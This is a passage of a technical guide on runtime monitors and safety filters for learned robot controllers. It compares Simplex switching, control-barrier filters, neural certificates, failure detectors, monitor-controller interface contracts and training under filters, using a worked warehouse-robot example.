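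A larger γ lets the robot keep its speed for longer and then slows it more sharply, which can fail because a real robot can't change its speed instantly. With γ = 4, the filter would permit 1.5 metres per second until 0.375 metres were left, but the robot needs 0.56 metres to stop. To fix this, the margin can include the braking distance, so that h = D − v²/(2a), where D is the gap to the obstacle after subtracting the clearance and a is the maximum braking. The command is now an acceleration. At D = 0.8 metres and v = 1.5 metres per second, h is 0.24 metres, and with γ = 1 the filter makes the robot brake at about 1.7 metres per second squared. Full braking at 2 metres per second squared would keep h constant, so the robot can always satisfy the condition.

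Hobbs and colleagues require in general that at least one possible command satisfy the condition in every state of the safe set. Meeting this requirement takes more care when people move. If h is just the distance and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a margin of 0.8 metres shrinks too fast even when the robot stands still, and only reversing would satisfy the condition. If h also subtracts the distance that the person covers while the robot brakes, full braking again keeps h constant until the robot stops. After that, the person may still walk into the robot, which passive safety allows.

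A control-barrier filter therefore has no separate fallback, but it needs a suitable h, and the main difficulty is finding one that doesn't rule out most of the warehouse. The optimisation must also succeed every time. Mehmood and colleagues point out that related methods become unsafe if the problem has no solution at some step or the solver performs badly, whereas Black-Box Simplex still has its stored plan.

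### Predictive and reachability-based filters

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts close to the network's command, stays within the limits and ends in a state where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. The robot carries out the first command, and then the search starts again. If a search fails, the rest of the previous sequence still leads to a safe state. This resembles Black-Box Simplex, except that one optimiser both finds the plan and enforces the limits, so its software needs more scrutiny than an untrusted planner would.

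These methods are only as good as their predictions. A reachability calculation can make a prediction more cautious by replacing the single predicted path with all the states the robot could reach, given stated limits on sensor error and disturbances. For their seven robots, which have simple linear dynamics and 28 state variables in total, Mehmood and colleagues needed about 1.5 milliseconds to allow for sensor error and about 2 milliseconds to allow for disturbances at every step. The fifteen F-16s have 240 variables and nonlinear dynamics, and for them the monitor simulated a single path per aircraft, with no allowance for uncertainty. When a monitor is said to "use reachability", it is therefore worth checking how large a system it was tried on.

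### Learned switches

Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to find a switching rule that is less restrictive than the recoverable set. Their switch earns one point for every step the untrusted controller is in charge and incurs a large penalty for an unsafe state. They derive how large the penalty has to be, which is about 1,485 points with their settings for a run of 400 steps. Later rewards and penalties count for less, but even on the last step this penalty would cancel the highest total a run could earn. They prove that if the best possible rule has a total of zero or more, that rule is safe.

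The proof applies only to the best rule, which training may not find. In experiments with simulated vehicles and aircraft following a leader, the learned switch caused no collisions, even from starting positions not used in training. It often used the untrusted controller over 50 per cent more than the two lookahead methods did, though in two scenarios one of the lookahead methods used it more. The lookahead methods also sometimes violated safety.

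The switch has this extra freedom because it was trained with a particular controller, so a new controller means training and testing the switch again.

### Neural certificates

A certificate is a function, such as the barrier function h, that proves a system safe if the function satisfies certain conditions. When engineers can't write down a suitable h, they can train a neural network to represent it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes how researchers often train such a certificate together with the control policy. A learning program proposes both, and a verifier searches for states that violate the conditions. The program adds any violations to its training data and tries again, until the verifier finds none or time runs out.

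If the finished proof shows that every safe state has at least one possible robot command that satisfies the barrier condition, engineers can use the certificate to build a filter for any controller. If it shows only that the policy's own commands satisfy the condition, the proof applies only to that policy and no longer applies once the team retrains it, even if the certificate network hasn't changed. An assessor should therefore ask for the exact statement that the verifier proved, especially after joint training, which adjusts the policy and the certificate to fit each other.

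Verification is also slow. Henzinger and colleagues use the example of one satellite approaching another, which has only six state variables. A certificate with two layers of eight neurons took 50 seconds to verify, and one with four such layers took 253 seconds. The verifier had not finished after two hours on a certificate with eight layers of sixteen neurons.

The monitor therefore checks the certificate during operation, only in the region the satellite could soon reach. From the current state and the known limits on thrust, it calculates all states reachable within a fixed time. If none is unsafe, it does nothing more. If some are, it finds the boundary of the certified set and checks the certificate there, piece by piece, because this sort of neural network is linear within each piece. A violation triggers the fail-safe. On average, a check took less than 16 milliseconds, in a system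 that issues a command every 100 milliseconds.

With this method, the team has to trust the model of the dynamics, the stated limits on the commands, the verification software and the fail-safe, but it no longer has to trust the certificate everywhere in advance. The proof also requires each check to finish before the next observation and to look ahead by the time the fail-safe needs plus two observation intervals. For a robot that needs 0.75 seconds to brake and makes an observation every 0.05 seconds, each check must look ahead 0.85 seconds.

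Looking further ahead can cause unnecessary alarms. For the certificate on which the offline verifier ran out of time, the monitor reported violations from 5 of 323 starting states when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and from 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The satellite might never have flown through some of those faulty regions. Because the monitor doesn't withdraw alarms, a long lookahead could end many runs that would have gone well.

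Although the monitor has no access to the policy, its guarantee would hold after a change of policy only if its check covered every command within the command limits. The paper defines the certificate's conditions for the commands that the policy actually issues, while the monitor has only the limits on those commands. Showing that one command within the limits would be safe does not show that the policy will choose it. Checking every command is stricter and would probably cause more alarms.

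### Failure detectors

None of the filters described so far would react if the robot drove safely to the wrong shelf or kept fumbling a parcel. Such failures are hard to express as conditions on speed and distance, so failure detectors look for signs of trouble in the controller's inputs or outputs. Some score how unusual an observation is compared with those from successful runs, and others score how inconsistent the controller's actions are.

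*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops a detector that measures how inconsistent a policy's successive plans are. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. At each step, the detector samples many plans, measures how much their distribution has changed in the overlap, and adds the result to a running score. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side should settle on one, and the score builds up if its plans keep switching. The alarm threshold is the score that 95 per cent of the policy's successful runs stay below.

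In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, this detector caught 99 per cent of the failures and raised a false alarm in 6 per cent of the successful runs. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, detectors based on unusual observations raised an alarm in every run, including the 41 per cent in which the policy succeeded. But a policy can also fail while acting consistently, for instance by stalling, and the inconsistency score caught only 44 per cent of such failures. Agia therefore added a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about video, to check whether the robot was making progress, and the combination caught 93 per cent.

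On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. This is encouraging, but with only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The vision-language model also took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the warehouse robot could drive 21 metres in that time.

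The only formal guarantee limits false alarms, and it holds only for runs that resemble the successful ones used to set the threshold. Agia offers no guarantee that the detector will catch a failure. The rates of false alarms and missed failures are both specific to one controller. A retrained network that revises its route more often will exceed the old threshold more often, even if every revision is sensible, while one that commits to a wrong plan will stay below it. Detectors that read a network's internal activations depend on it even more closely. Retraining can change what those activations represent, so the detector may need retraining as well as a new threshold. Even when the network stays the same, deployment can differ from the runs used for calibration, for example in lighting or in the wording of an instruction. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this related weakness of activation-based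 detectors.

A failure detector is therefore a useful addition to a controller-independent monitor but a poor replacement for one. In the warehouse, the braking monitor could protect people while a detector stops the robot from misplacing goods. The argument that people are safe would then not depend on the detector's error rates.

### The assumptions side by side

| Type | Dynamics | Sensing | Fallback | Controller | Typical cost | Which certificate survives a change of controller |
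|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | Model of the next step and of the fallback's path | State within a stated error | Safe throughout the recoverable set | Any | Finding the recoverable set; abrupt interventions | The safety proof, but not the rate of interventions |
| Black-Box Simplex | Model accurate to the end of each plan | State within a stated error | Any planner, plus one safe plan at the start | Any | Simulating a whole plan at every step | The safety proof, but not transparency |
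| Control-barrier filter | Model of how commands change h; actuator limits | State within a stated error, including speeds | None, but a safe command must always exist | Any | Finding h; a small optimisation at every step | The safety proof, but not the rate of interventions |
| Predictive or reachability-based filter | Model, with limits on disturbances if it allows for them | State within a stated error | A reachable end state that is safe for good | Any | Computation that grows quickly with the number of variables | The safety proof, but not the rate of interventions |
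| Learned switch | Realistic simulator | As in training | The one from training | The one from training | Millions of simulated steps | None without new training and tests |
| Neural certificate for one policy | Model of the robot under that policy | State within a stated error | None | The verified policy | Minutes to hours of verification, or no result | None until the verifier succeeds again |
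| Neural certificate checked at run time | Model over the lookahead time | State within a stated error | A fail-safe that works within the lookahead time | Any that respects the command limits | Milliseconds per step; alarms for faults the robot may never reach | The run-time guarantee, if the check covers every permitted command |
| Failure detector | No model | Observations like those in calibration | A stop or a call for help | The one that produced the calibration runs | Collecting successful runs; missed failures | None without new calibration |

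## Defining the interface between monitor and controller

A monitor can guarantee safety regardless of the learned controller's behavior only if it gets correct data in time and the controller cannot bypass it to command the motors. Both conditions depend on the interface, meaning the signals, deadlines and switching rules that connect the monitor and controller. Engineers should write these down early, because whoever assesses the monitor will rely on them without examining the controller.

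### The components in F3269

The aviation standard F3269 contains a reference design. Its current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), and Nagarajan and colleagues describe the draft of it. Four kinds of component surround the controller:

- The input manager checks incoming data and passes on what the other components may use.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour and selects which source is in control.
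- The switch connects the selected source to the rest of the machine.
- One or more recovery functions, the fallbacks, keep the machine safe.

All four must be "assured", meaning the manufacturer has enough evidence that they work. Data can also be assured or unassured, and an assured component may use unassured data only after validation and consistency checks.

In the warehouse, a certified laser scanner delivers assured data. A speed estimate from the network's own computer is unassured, but the input manager could compare it with a reading from a sensor on another wheel. The network's commands also need checking, because the network could divide zero by zero and output "not a number", a special value for undefined results. Every greater-than comparison with this value is false, so a monitor that brakes if the commanded speed is greater than 1.5 metres per second would not brake. An input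 manager that accepts only numbers from 0 to 1.5 would reject the value. In the draft's diagram, the controller's output went straight to the monitor and the switch, and the working group was still discussing whether to route it through the input manager first.

F3269 allows the monitor to watch either the controller or the whole machine. The warehouse's braking monitor watches the machine, so its interface with the network is little more than the switch. A safety filter has to read every command, so the engineers have more to specify and more to check after a change.

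Monitors can request conflicting actions. On a slope, one might request full braking because a person is close, while another requests a gentle stop because the load could tip. The draft requires a clear order of priority for such cases, and the switch must receive a single, unambiguous selection.

### What the interface document fixes

For the warehouse robot, the document might contain these entries:

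| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Distance | Metres from the robot's front edge to the nearest object, at most 0.1 m too long |
| Scans | One every 0.04 s, each arriving within 0.02 s |
| Network's command | Forward speed in m/s and turning rate in radians/s, with a time stamp, every 0.1 s |
| Deadline | Brakes act within 0.2 s after a person crosses the threshold |
| Missing scans | Tolerate one; brake if two in a row are missing |
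| Missing commands | Repeat the last command once, then brake |
| Authority over the motors | Emergency stop button first, then the monitor, then the network |
| Return of control | Robot at a standstill and everybody at least 3.2 m away for 2 s |
| Status signal | Tells the network whether its commands are reaching the motors |

Each signal needs a defined reference point as well as a unit. If the scanner sits 0.3 metres behind the robot's front edge and the monitor uses the scanner's raw readings, a reading of 2.48 metres means a real gap of 2.18 metres, which is too short.

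The 0.2-second limit covers the delays of several components. Waiting for the next scan takes up to 0.04 seconds, and a missing scan adds another 0.04. Sending the scan takes 0.02 seconds, the monitor's program 0.02, and the switch and brakes 0.08. Any overrun requires a larger distance threshold, because the robot and the person approach each other at up to 3.1 metres per second. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds raises the threshold by 0.62 metres, from 2.48 to 3.10 metres.

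Even when a monitor decides correctly, the system can fail if the fallback responds too late. *SOTER* (2019), by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, presents a programming framework for monitored robots and uses it to build the software of a surveillance drone. The monitor runs at fixed intervals and switches to the fallback if any possible command could make the drone unsafe within the next two intervals, because one interval may pass before the next check and another before the fallback acts. In 104 hours of simulated flight, a fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched in time but the computer had run the fallback too late. If the two counts don't overlap, nearly a quarter of the takeovers failed. The researchers believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would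 prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one. An appendix to ASTM F3269 includes an example of a timing and latency requirement.

It also has to be clear what controls the motors when something breaks. The switch should keep the network connected only while it receives a continuous signal from the monitor, so that the robot brakes if a cable breaks or the monitor crashes. For the same reason, the robot should start with the fallback in control, as the drone does.

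### Handing control back

The drone's monitor returns control to the untrusted controller only in states from which no command could make the drone unsafe within two intervals. Returning control is therefore safe whatever the untrusted controller does next, and that controller keeps control for at least one interval. A second condition requires the fallback to eventually bring the drone into such a state. Desai and colleagues report that switching between the two controllers gave a good compromise between speed and safety. A route took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, which sometimes hit obstacles, 24 seconds with the fallback alone, and 14 seconds with the monitor switching between them.

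The warehouse robot can't meet the second condition, because braking doesn't make people walk away. Safety doesn't depend on that condition, but the interface document should limit how long the robot waits before calling an operator, perhaps to one minute.

The network also needs the status signal, which shows when it has lost control. Without it, the network may keep commanding full speed while the robot stands still, and the robot will lurch forward when the switch reconnects them. With the signal, the network can start again from the current camera image, and the switch can accept only commands time-stamped after control returns.

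### Controllers that send several commands at once

Suppose the warehouse network sends ten commands at a time, covering the next second. If the monitor checks each sequence only when it arrives, it may take another second to detect a person who crosses the threshold just afterwards. This raises the reaction time from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds and the threshold from 2.48 to 5.58 metres.

The better solution is to store the sequence on the network's side of the switch and release one command at a time, while the monitor keeps checking every scan. The threshold then stays at 2.48 metres. This doesn't work if the motor drive accepts whole sequences and finishes them regardless of the switch, so the engineers have to check that the brakes can interrupt it. After an intervention, the robot must delete the remaining commands, because the network planned them for an earlier scene.

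Safety filters cause a subtler problem, because changing one command can make later commands in the sequence wrong. For example, a network might send a sequence that drives the robot at 1.5 metres per second for 0.4 seconds and then turns it left into an aisle. If the filter reduces the speed to 0.8 metres per second, the robot covers 0.32 metres instead of 0.60 and turns 0.28 metres too early, towards the end of a shelf. Each command may have been reasonable when the network produced it. To avoid this problem, the network could send positions instead of speeds, or the filter could discard the rest of the sequence whenever it changes a command.

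Checking a whole plan in advance is still useful, because the fallback can take over before the robot gets into difficulty. Desai and colleagues inserted bugs into the drone's route planner so that some routes ran through obstacles, then wrapped the planner in a monitored module to keep those routes from reaching the drone. One check per route was enough there because the obstacles stood still and the software knew where they were. Other aircraft move, so the collision-avoidance demonstration in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) also predicts the approaching aircraft's path. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a plan, and the monitor predicts where each plan would take the aircraft, assesses the separation between the two aircraft and selects a plan. This assessment covers only the time until the plan ends, and one scenario involved replanning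 to extend it.

### A contract for the warehouse robot

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The contract for the warehouse monitor and its switch could begin with these assumptions:

| Assumption | What ensures it |
|---|---|
| People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s | A site rule against running |
| The robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s | A speed limiter in the motor drive |
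| The brakes act within 0.08 s of the signal and slow the robot by at least 2 m/s every second | Brake tests, a load sensor, and a geofence around wet floors |
| The scanner detects everybody in range and meets the limits on error and timing in the interface document | The scanner's certificate and a daily check |
| The monitor's program finishes within 0.02 s of receiving a scan | A processor that runs nothing else |
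| Nobody first comes into view closer than 2.48 m while the robot is at full speed | A geofence that lowers the speed limit at blind corners |
| The network can reach the motors only through the switch | The wiring, and an inspection of it |
| The robot starts from a standstill | Brakes that stay on at power-up |

If all of these hold, the monitor guarantees the following, whatever the network commands:

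1. The brakes act within 0.2 seconds after a person comes closer than 2.48 metres.
2. The robot stops within 0.95 seconds of that moment, and before it touches the person.
3. The network regains control only under the return conditions in the interface document.

The contract stays valid when the network is retrained because none of its assumptions depend on the network. A change of brakes, a heavier load or a new site where people run would invalidate it.

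The network needs its own contract for the robot to be useful. This contract could assume that the status signal is correct and guarantee that the robot keeps far enough away from people for the monitor to make at most one unnecessary stop in 100 hours. If a retrained network doesn't meet this guarantee, the owner loses time but nobody gets hurt. With two separate contracts, the team knows which tests to repeat after retraining.

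They are easy to mix up when the engineers want a shorter threshold. At a speed of 1.0 metre per second, the stopping-distance formula gives

d = 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.67 metres.

A threshold of 1.67 metres is therefore valid only if the robot's speed stays at or below 1.0 metre per second. The team might write "the network" in the right-hand column because the network has never driven faster than that near people. The guarantee would then be controller-specific. If the next version drives at 1.5 metres per second and a person comes towards it, the robot can still be moving at about 0.8 metres per second when they collide.

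A limiter in the motor drive, outside the network, therefore has to enforce the speed cap, and the engineers have to develop it as rigorously as the monitor. The cap also slows the robot in empty aisles. Adding a second, more distant threshold could restrict the cap to times when somebody is near, but the monitor would then have to allow for the time the robot needs to slow down.

*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* describes a way to automatically derive the conditions that a network interpreting sensor data must meet. The method analyses the system without the network and finds the weakest assumption about the network that makes the system safe, so it excludes no network that would have been safe. A monitor can then check this assumption during operation.

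### Contracts in software tools

In the SOTER framework, the programmer declares an untrusted controller, a fallback controller, the interval between checks, and the conditions for switching in each direction. The compiler checks the declaration and generates the monitor. Both controllers must run at least as often as the monitor and write to the same outputs. The programmer must use other tools to show that the fallback keeps the drone safe. The programmer doesn't have to prove anything about the untrusted controller, but the analysis needs the set of all commands it could issue.

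Programmers can combine several such modules if no two write to the same output. The drone has separate modules for its route, movements and battery. Sometimes one module can switch safely only if another switches too, and Desai and colleagues left that coordination to future work. Their case study also assumes that the drone's position estimates can be trusted, that there is no wind and that obstacles do not move, so an assessor would have to add these assumptions.

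*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft. The network estimates the centreline's position from camera images, and the monitors must keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway. The engineers described the components and their connections in AADL, an architecture description language, and attached contracts that a tool called AGREE verifies. In the warehouse, such a tool could compare the scanner's guarantee with the monitor's assumption. If purchasing picked a cheaper scanner with an error of 0.15 metres, the check would fail before anybody installed it.

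Another tool, Resolute, ties the safety argument to the same model. The team also generated two critical components from formal specifications, along with proofs of their correctness. One selects the most trustworthy monitor, and the other commands normal taxiing, slow taxiing or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

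To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both cases a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the parts work together, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate.

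AGREE handles true-or-false values, integers and real numbers, so it suits switching logic as well as physical limits. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* proposes using it for the higher levels of an aircraft's control. At the flight-management level, for example, a contract assumes valid inputs and working control loops below, and guarantees that the aircraft stays at a safe distance from its surroundings and follows its path. The paper leaves the mission-specific contracts to be determined, probably because a good mission is much harder to define than a safe distance. Contracts also need testing against broken components. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* also analyzes the same kind of model under fault conditions, including an unreliable sensor.

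### Independence and hidden couplings

A single shared part can break several assumptions at once. If the monitor runs on the network's processor, a larger network may make it miss its deadline. If both use the same power supply, a surge in the network's demand could restart the scanner. The monitor should therefore have its own sensor, processor and power supply. Where the two must share something, the engineers have to show freedom from interference, meaning that no fault in the network can corrupt or delay the monitor. SOTER keeps the flags that enable each controller's output in shared memory, so an assessor should ask what stops a faulty controller from overwriting them.

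Ancel et al. (2024) apply the same principle in a NASA flight-test architecture for drones over cities. The runtime assurance software runs independently of the unassured autopilot, and either the system or a pilot can start the emergency action.

A monitor and controller can still be coupled when they run on separate hardware. Suppose the warehouse monitor gets its distances from the network's person detector. If the detector misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, the network keeps driving and the monitor doesn't brake. A second detector on its own computer may miss the worker too if the team trained both detectors on the same images and none of them show crouching workers. A monitor that reads the network's internal features, as some failure detectors do, can stop working after the team retrains the network, even though the interface document still looks correct.

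The Collins demonstration has couplings of this kind, although its monitors use different methods. One integrates GPS velocity, one finds the centreline in images by conventional computer vision, and one integrates acceleration. The vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, and the acceleration monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates, so a wrong visual estimate could spread to all three. The vision monitor and the network both depend on camera images, so glare might cause errors in both. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume after a slowdown or halt. The team would have to recalibrate this monitor after retraining the network, even though the other three don't depend on the network.

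### Certified control

A laser scanner and a short program are enough to monitor a slow warehouse robot, but on a road, perception is harder than control. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be simple enough to verify while also braking only when necessary and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. For example, a monitor may miss a motorcycle if it ignores nearby laser reflections until they make up a tenth of the total. A more sensitive monitor brakes for snowflakes, and adding software to filter out the snow would make the monitor too complex to verify.

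Their proposal leaves the difficult work to the controller but makes it send a certificate with each command as evidence. The certificate contains the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave some out but can't invent any. Each laser reading shows that the line from the sensor to the reflecting point is clear. If enough distant points cover the lane ahead, no obstacle wider than the gaps between them can be there.

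The controller may use any method to remove snowflakes. If it also removes the reflections from a fallen branch, the remaining points have a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. Chow and colleagues tested both cases on a small racing car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when the controller removed only the confetti, and rejected it when the controller also removed the cables. The monitor's program had 82 lines, compared with 2,231 for the controller's part.

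This helps separate certification because a retrained controller can't make the laser check accept a gap that is too wide, although it may choose its points badly and cause more stops. How strict the check is depends on its settings. One setting the researchers describe rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour, so it would reveal a car but not a motorcycle. The monitor also has to rely on the sensor. A signature proves where a reading came from but not when, so the signed data should include the time. Otherwise, a faulty controller could submit an old scan of an empty road.

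The approach is weaker when the evidence needs interpretation. For lane markings, the controller proposes two lines, and the monitor checks that they are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. This took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which would add 0.56 metres to the warehouse threshold. A strip of sunlight along a concrete barrier might also pass the check. Chow and colleagues therefore added laser points to show that the lines lie on the ground, but the controller calculates where the ground is and supplies no evidence for it. The monitor's safety argument then depends on part of the controller again, so retraining or rewriting that part would reopen the argument.

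Certified control is also less suited to a network that turns camera images directly into motor commands, like the one in the warehouse, because the network may produce no intermediate result from which to build a certificate. The engineers could write a separate program that selects scanner points to show that the path is clear. They would still need the contract's assumption about walking speed, because a person could walk into a clear path before the robot stops.

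## Training a controller that will run under a monitor

The warehouse monitor's contract holds whatever the network commands, so no training method can break it as long as the threshold stays the same. Training still affects how well the robot works, how often it stops, and how often the monitor is the only thing preventing an accident. Engineers can train the network without the monitor and add it later, train with the monitor active, with or without a penalty for interventions, or train the network and a learned monitor together. Most published experiments on these approaches used safety filters, and most ran in simulation.

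### Adding the monitor after training

When a network trains without a safety filter, its commands are always carried out, so it may keep commanding full speed after a filter is added and slows the robot down. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which controllers trained without regard to a filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the system chatter.

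*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated touchdown game between two four-legged robots to measure the effect of adding a safety filter after training. Each robot tries to cross the other's end line first, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. The researchers first trained the filter against an opponent that tried to force accidents, then trained a policy (a learned controller) with the filter active. They also trained policies without the filter, using four standard methods that discourage violations, and tested each policy with and without the filter. The arrows in the table show what changed when the researchers added the filter after training.

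| Training method | Wins, equal roles (%) | Games without a violation, equal roles (%) | Wins, attack and defence (%) | Games without a violation, attack and defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Penalise violations | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| Violation budget, CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
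| Violation budget, Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
| Train with the filter active | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

The filter made play safer in seven of the eight comparisons, but in four of them the policy won less often. In the attack-and-defence game, the filter cut the win rate of the method that ends a run at the first violation by 22 percentage points without making it safer, although this method's results varied widely between training runs. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes too often for the robot to play well.

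The policy trained with the filter also did best against a human on real hardware, completing its task in seven of ten trials in each role. The other policies ran without a filter in those trials, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from training with one.

A team that can't retrain its network can have the robot simulate the retraining instead. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot does this before it acts, using a model of its surroundings and of the filter. This improves its choices only as far as the model is accurate, and according to the paper, the model cannot fully capture how the robot and filter interact when the surroundings change.

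### Training with the monitor active

If the filter is active during training, it becomes part of the network's environment, much like friction. Oh and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this costs no performance in the long run. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. A command is safe if the next state is certain to lie in Ω* as well. A perfect filter φ has two properties:

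1. Whatever command a the network proposes in a state s of Ω*, the filter's output φ(s, a) is safe.
2. If a is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

In the filtered environment, a proposal has the effect and the reward of the command that the robot actually carries out:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

Here P gives the probability of the next state s′, and r is the reward. The theorem has three parts. First, the robot stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges in the filtered environment. Third, if a policy's total reward in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then a robot running that policy through the same filter is safe, and its total reward is within ε of the best that any safe policy could achieve.

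The third part follows from the filter's two properties. The best safe policy issues only safe commands, which the filter doesn't change, so the policy gets the same reward with the filter as without it. No policy can get more reward with the filter, because the robot then carries out only safe commands, which makes the policy and filter together a safe policy.

The first part is the most useful for certification because its guarantee doesn't depend on the controller. Engineers can compute the filter once and train any number of networks with it, provided the dynamics and the definition of an accident stay the same. The third part applies to the filter and controller as a pair, so a policy that was optimal with one filter may perform poorly with another, even if both filters are safe.

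Several of the theorem's assumptions fail on the warehouse robot:

| Assumption | Does it hold in the warehouse? |
|---|---|
| The filter uses the largest safe set and blocks no safe command | No. The monitor treats pallets as people, and its fixed threshold of 2.48 m stops a slow robot that needs much less room |
| The dynamics and rewards never change | No. Brakes wear, loads vary, and workers get used to the robot and walk closer to it |
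| Every training run starts in the safe set | Yes, because the robot starts at a standstill |
| The filter knows the true state | Only within the scanner's error, and not for people hidden behind a shelf |

These failures have different consequences. A filter that blocks too much can still be safe, but the network then learns the best behaviour the filter allows, which may be far from the best safe behaviour. Worn brakes or a hidden person can cause an accident whichever network is used. The starting condition may not hold for other robots, such as a humanoid that someone has just pushed hard towards a person.

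The second part also requires a learning algorithm with a convergence proof, and methods for training large neural networks generally don't have one. Even with such an algorithm, the theorem gives no estimate of how long training takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that either drives to a goal past four pillars or circles as fast as it can between walls. Exact methods for computing the safe set work up to about six state variables, but the car provides more than 40 observations, so they learned two approximate filters. One simulates the learned fallback and lets the car proceed only if the simulation ends with the car at a standstill. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter uses a learned estimate of how safe the state is. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without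 a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, training with the first filter was also considerably faster, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

### Dependence on the monitor

If the network requests 1.5 metres per second and the filter reduces this to 0.8, the reward r_φ is the same as if the network had requested 0.8, so training does not favour the safe request. A network that drives at every obstacle and relies on the filter to slow it down can therefore be optimal in the theorem's sense.

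Before the theorem existed, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to compare ways of using runtime assurance in training and to find out, among other things, whether agents become dependent on it (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). They repeated each combination of settings with ten random seeds because two training runs with identical settings can produce quite different controllers.

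A more recent experiment shows how large the effect can be. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. They used a control-barrier filter, a reward for safe requests, both or neither, and then tested the policies in 1,000 new layouts. The robot reached its goal this often:

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
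|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two policies trained with the filter look equally good when it is on, but when it is off, the one trained with only the filter does worse than the policy trained with neither safety measure. Yang and colleagues report one success rate per variant and no spread between training runs, but the gap is far too large to come from the choice of layouts.

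The drop likely has two causes. Training gave the filter-only policy no incentive to output safe commands. The filter had also always kept the policy out of some states, so it never learned to recover from them.

If every failure with the filter off counts as a demand, the filter-only policy produced 613 demands in 1,000 layouts, and the policy trained with both measures produced 73. Some of these failures may have been runs that exceeded the time limit. A filter that failed equally often per demand would then allow about eight times as many accidents with the filter-only policy. This difference is not visible in the success rates with the filter on, which were 98.8 and 99.0 per cent.

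Sometimes a controller's dependence on its monitor is visible at runtime because the monitor intervenes so often. The controllers in *Learning When to Act* (2026) normally choose both a command and how long to hold it. In a test with a fixed holding time, the pendulum controller learned only the command, and the monitor intervened in 80.6 per cent of the steps. The learned part contributed little, and the system behaved like a conventional controller.

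### Penalising interventions

The safety reward in CBF-RL penalises a request in proportion to how far it violates the filter's condition, and again for its distance from the corrected command. With h for the safety margin and γ for the constant in the filter's condition, it is

r_safety = min(dh/dt + γh, 0) + exp(−‖u_requested − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

For the warehouse robot with a margin of 0.8 metres and γ = 1, a request for 1.5 metres per second violates the condition by 0.7, and the filter changes the speed by the same amount. With σ = 0.5, the other two terms add −0.86. Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100, so this request would reduce the reward by 156 points, while a step towards the goal adds at most 20. A request for 0.8 metres per second incurs no penalty. The network therefore learns from every bad request, even though the filter prevents the collision.

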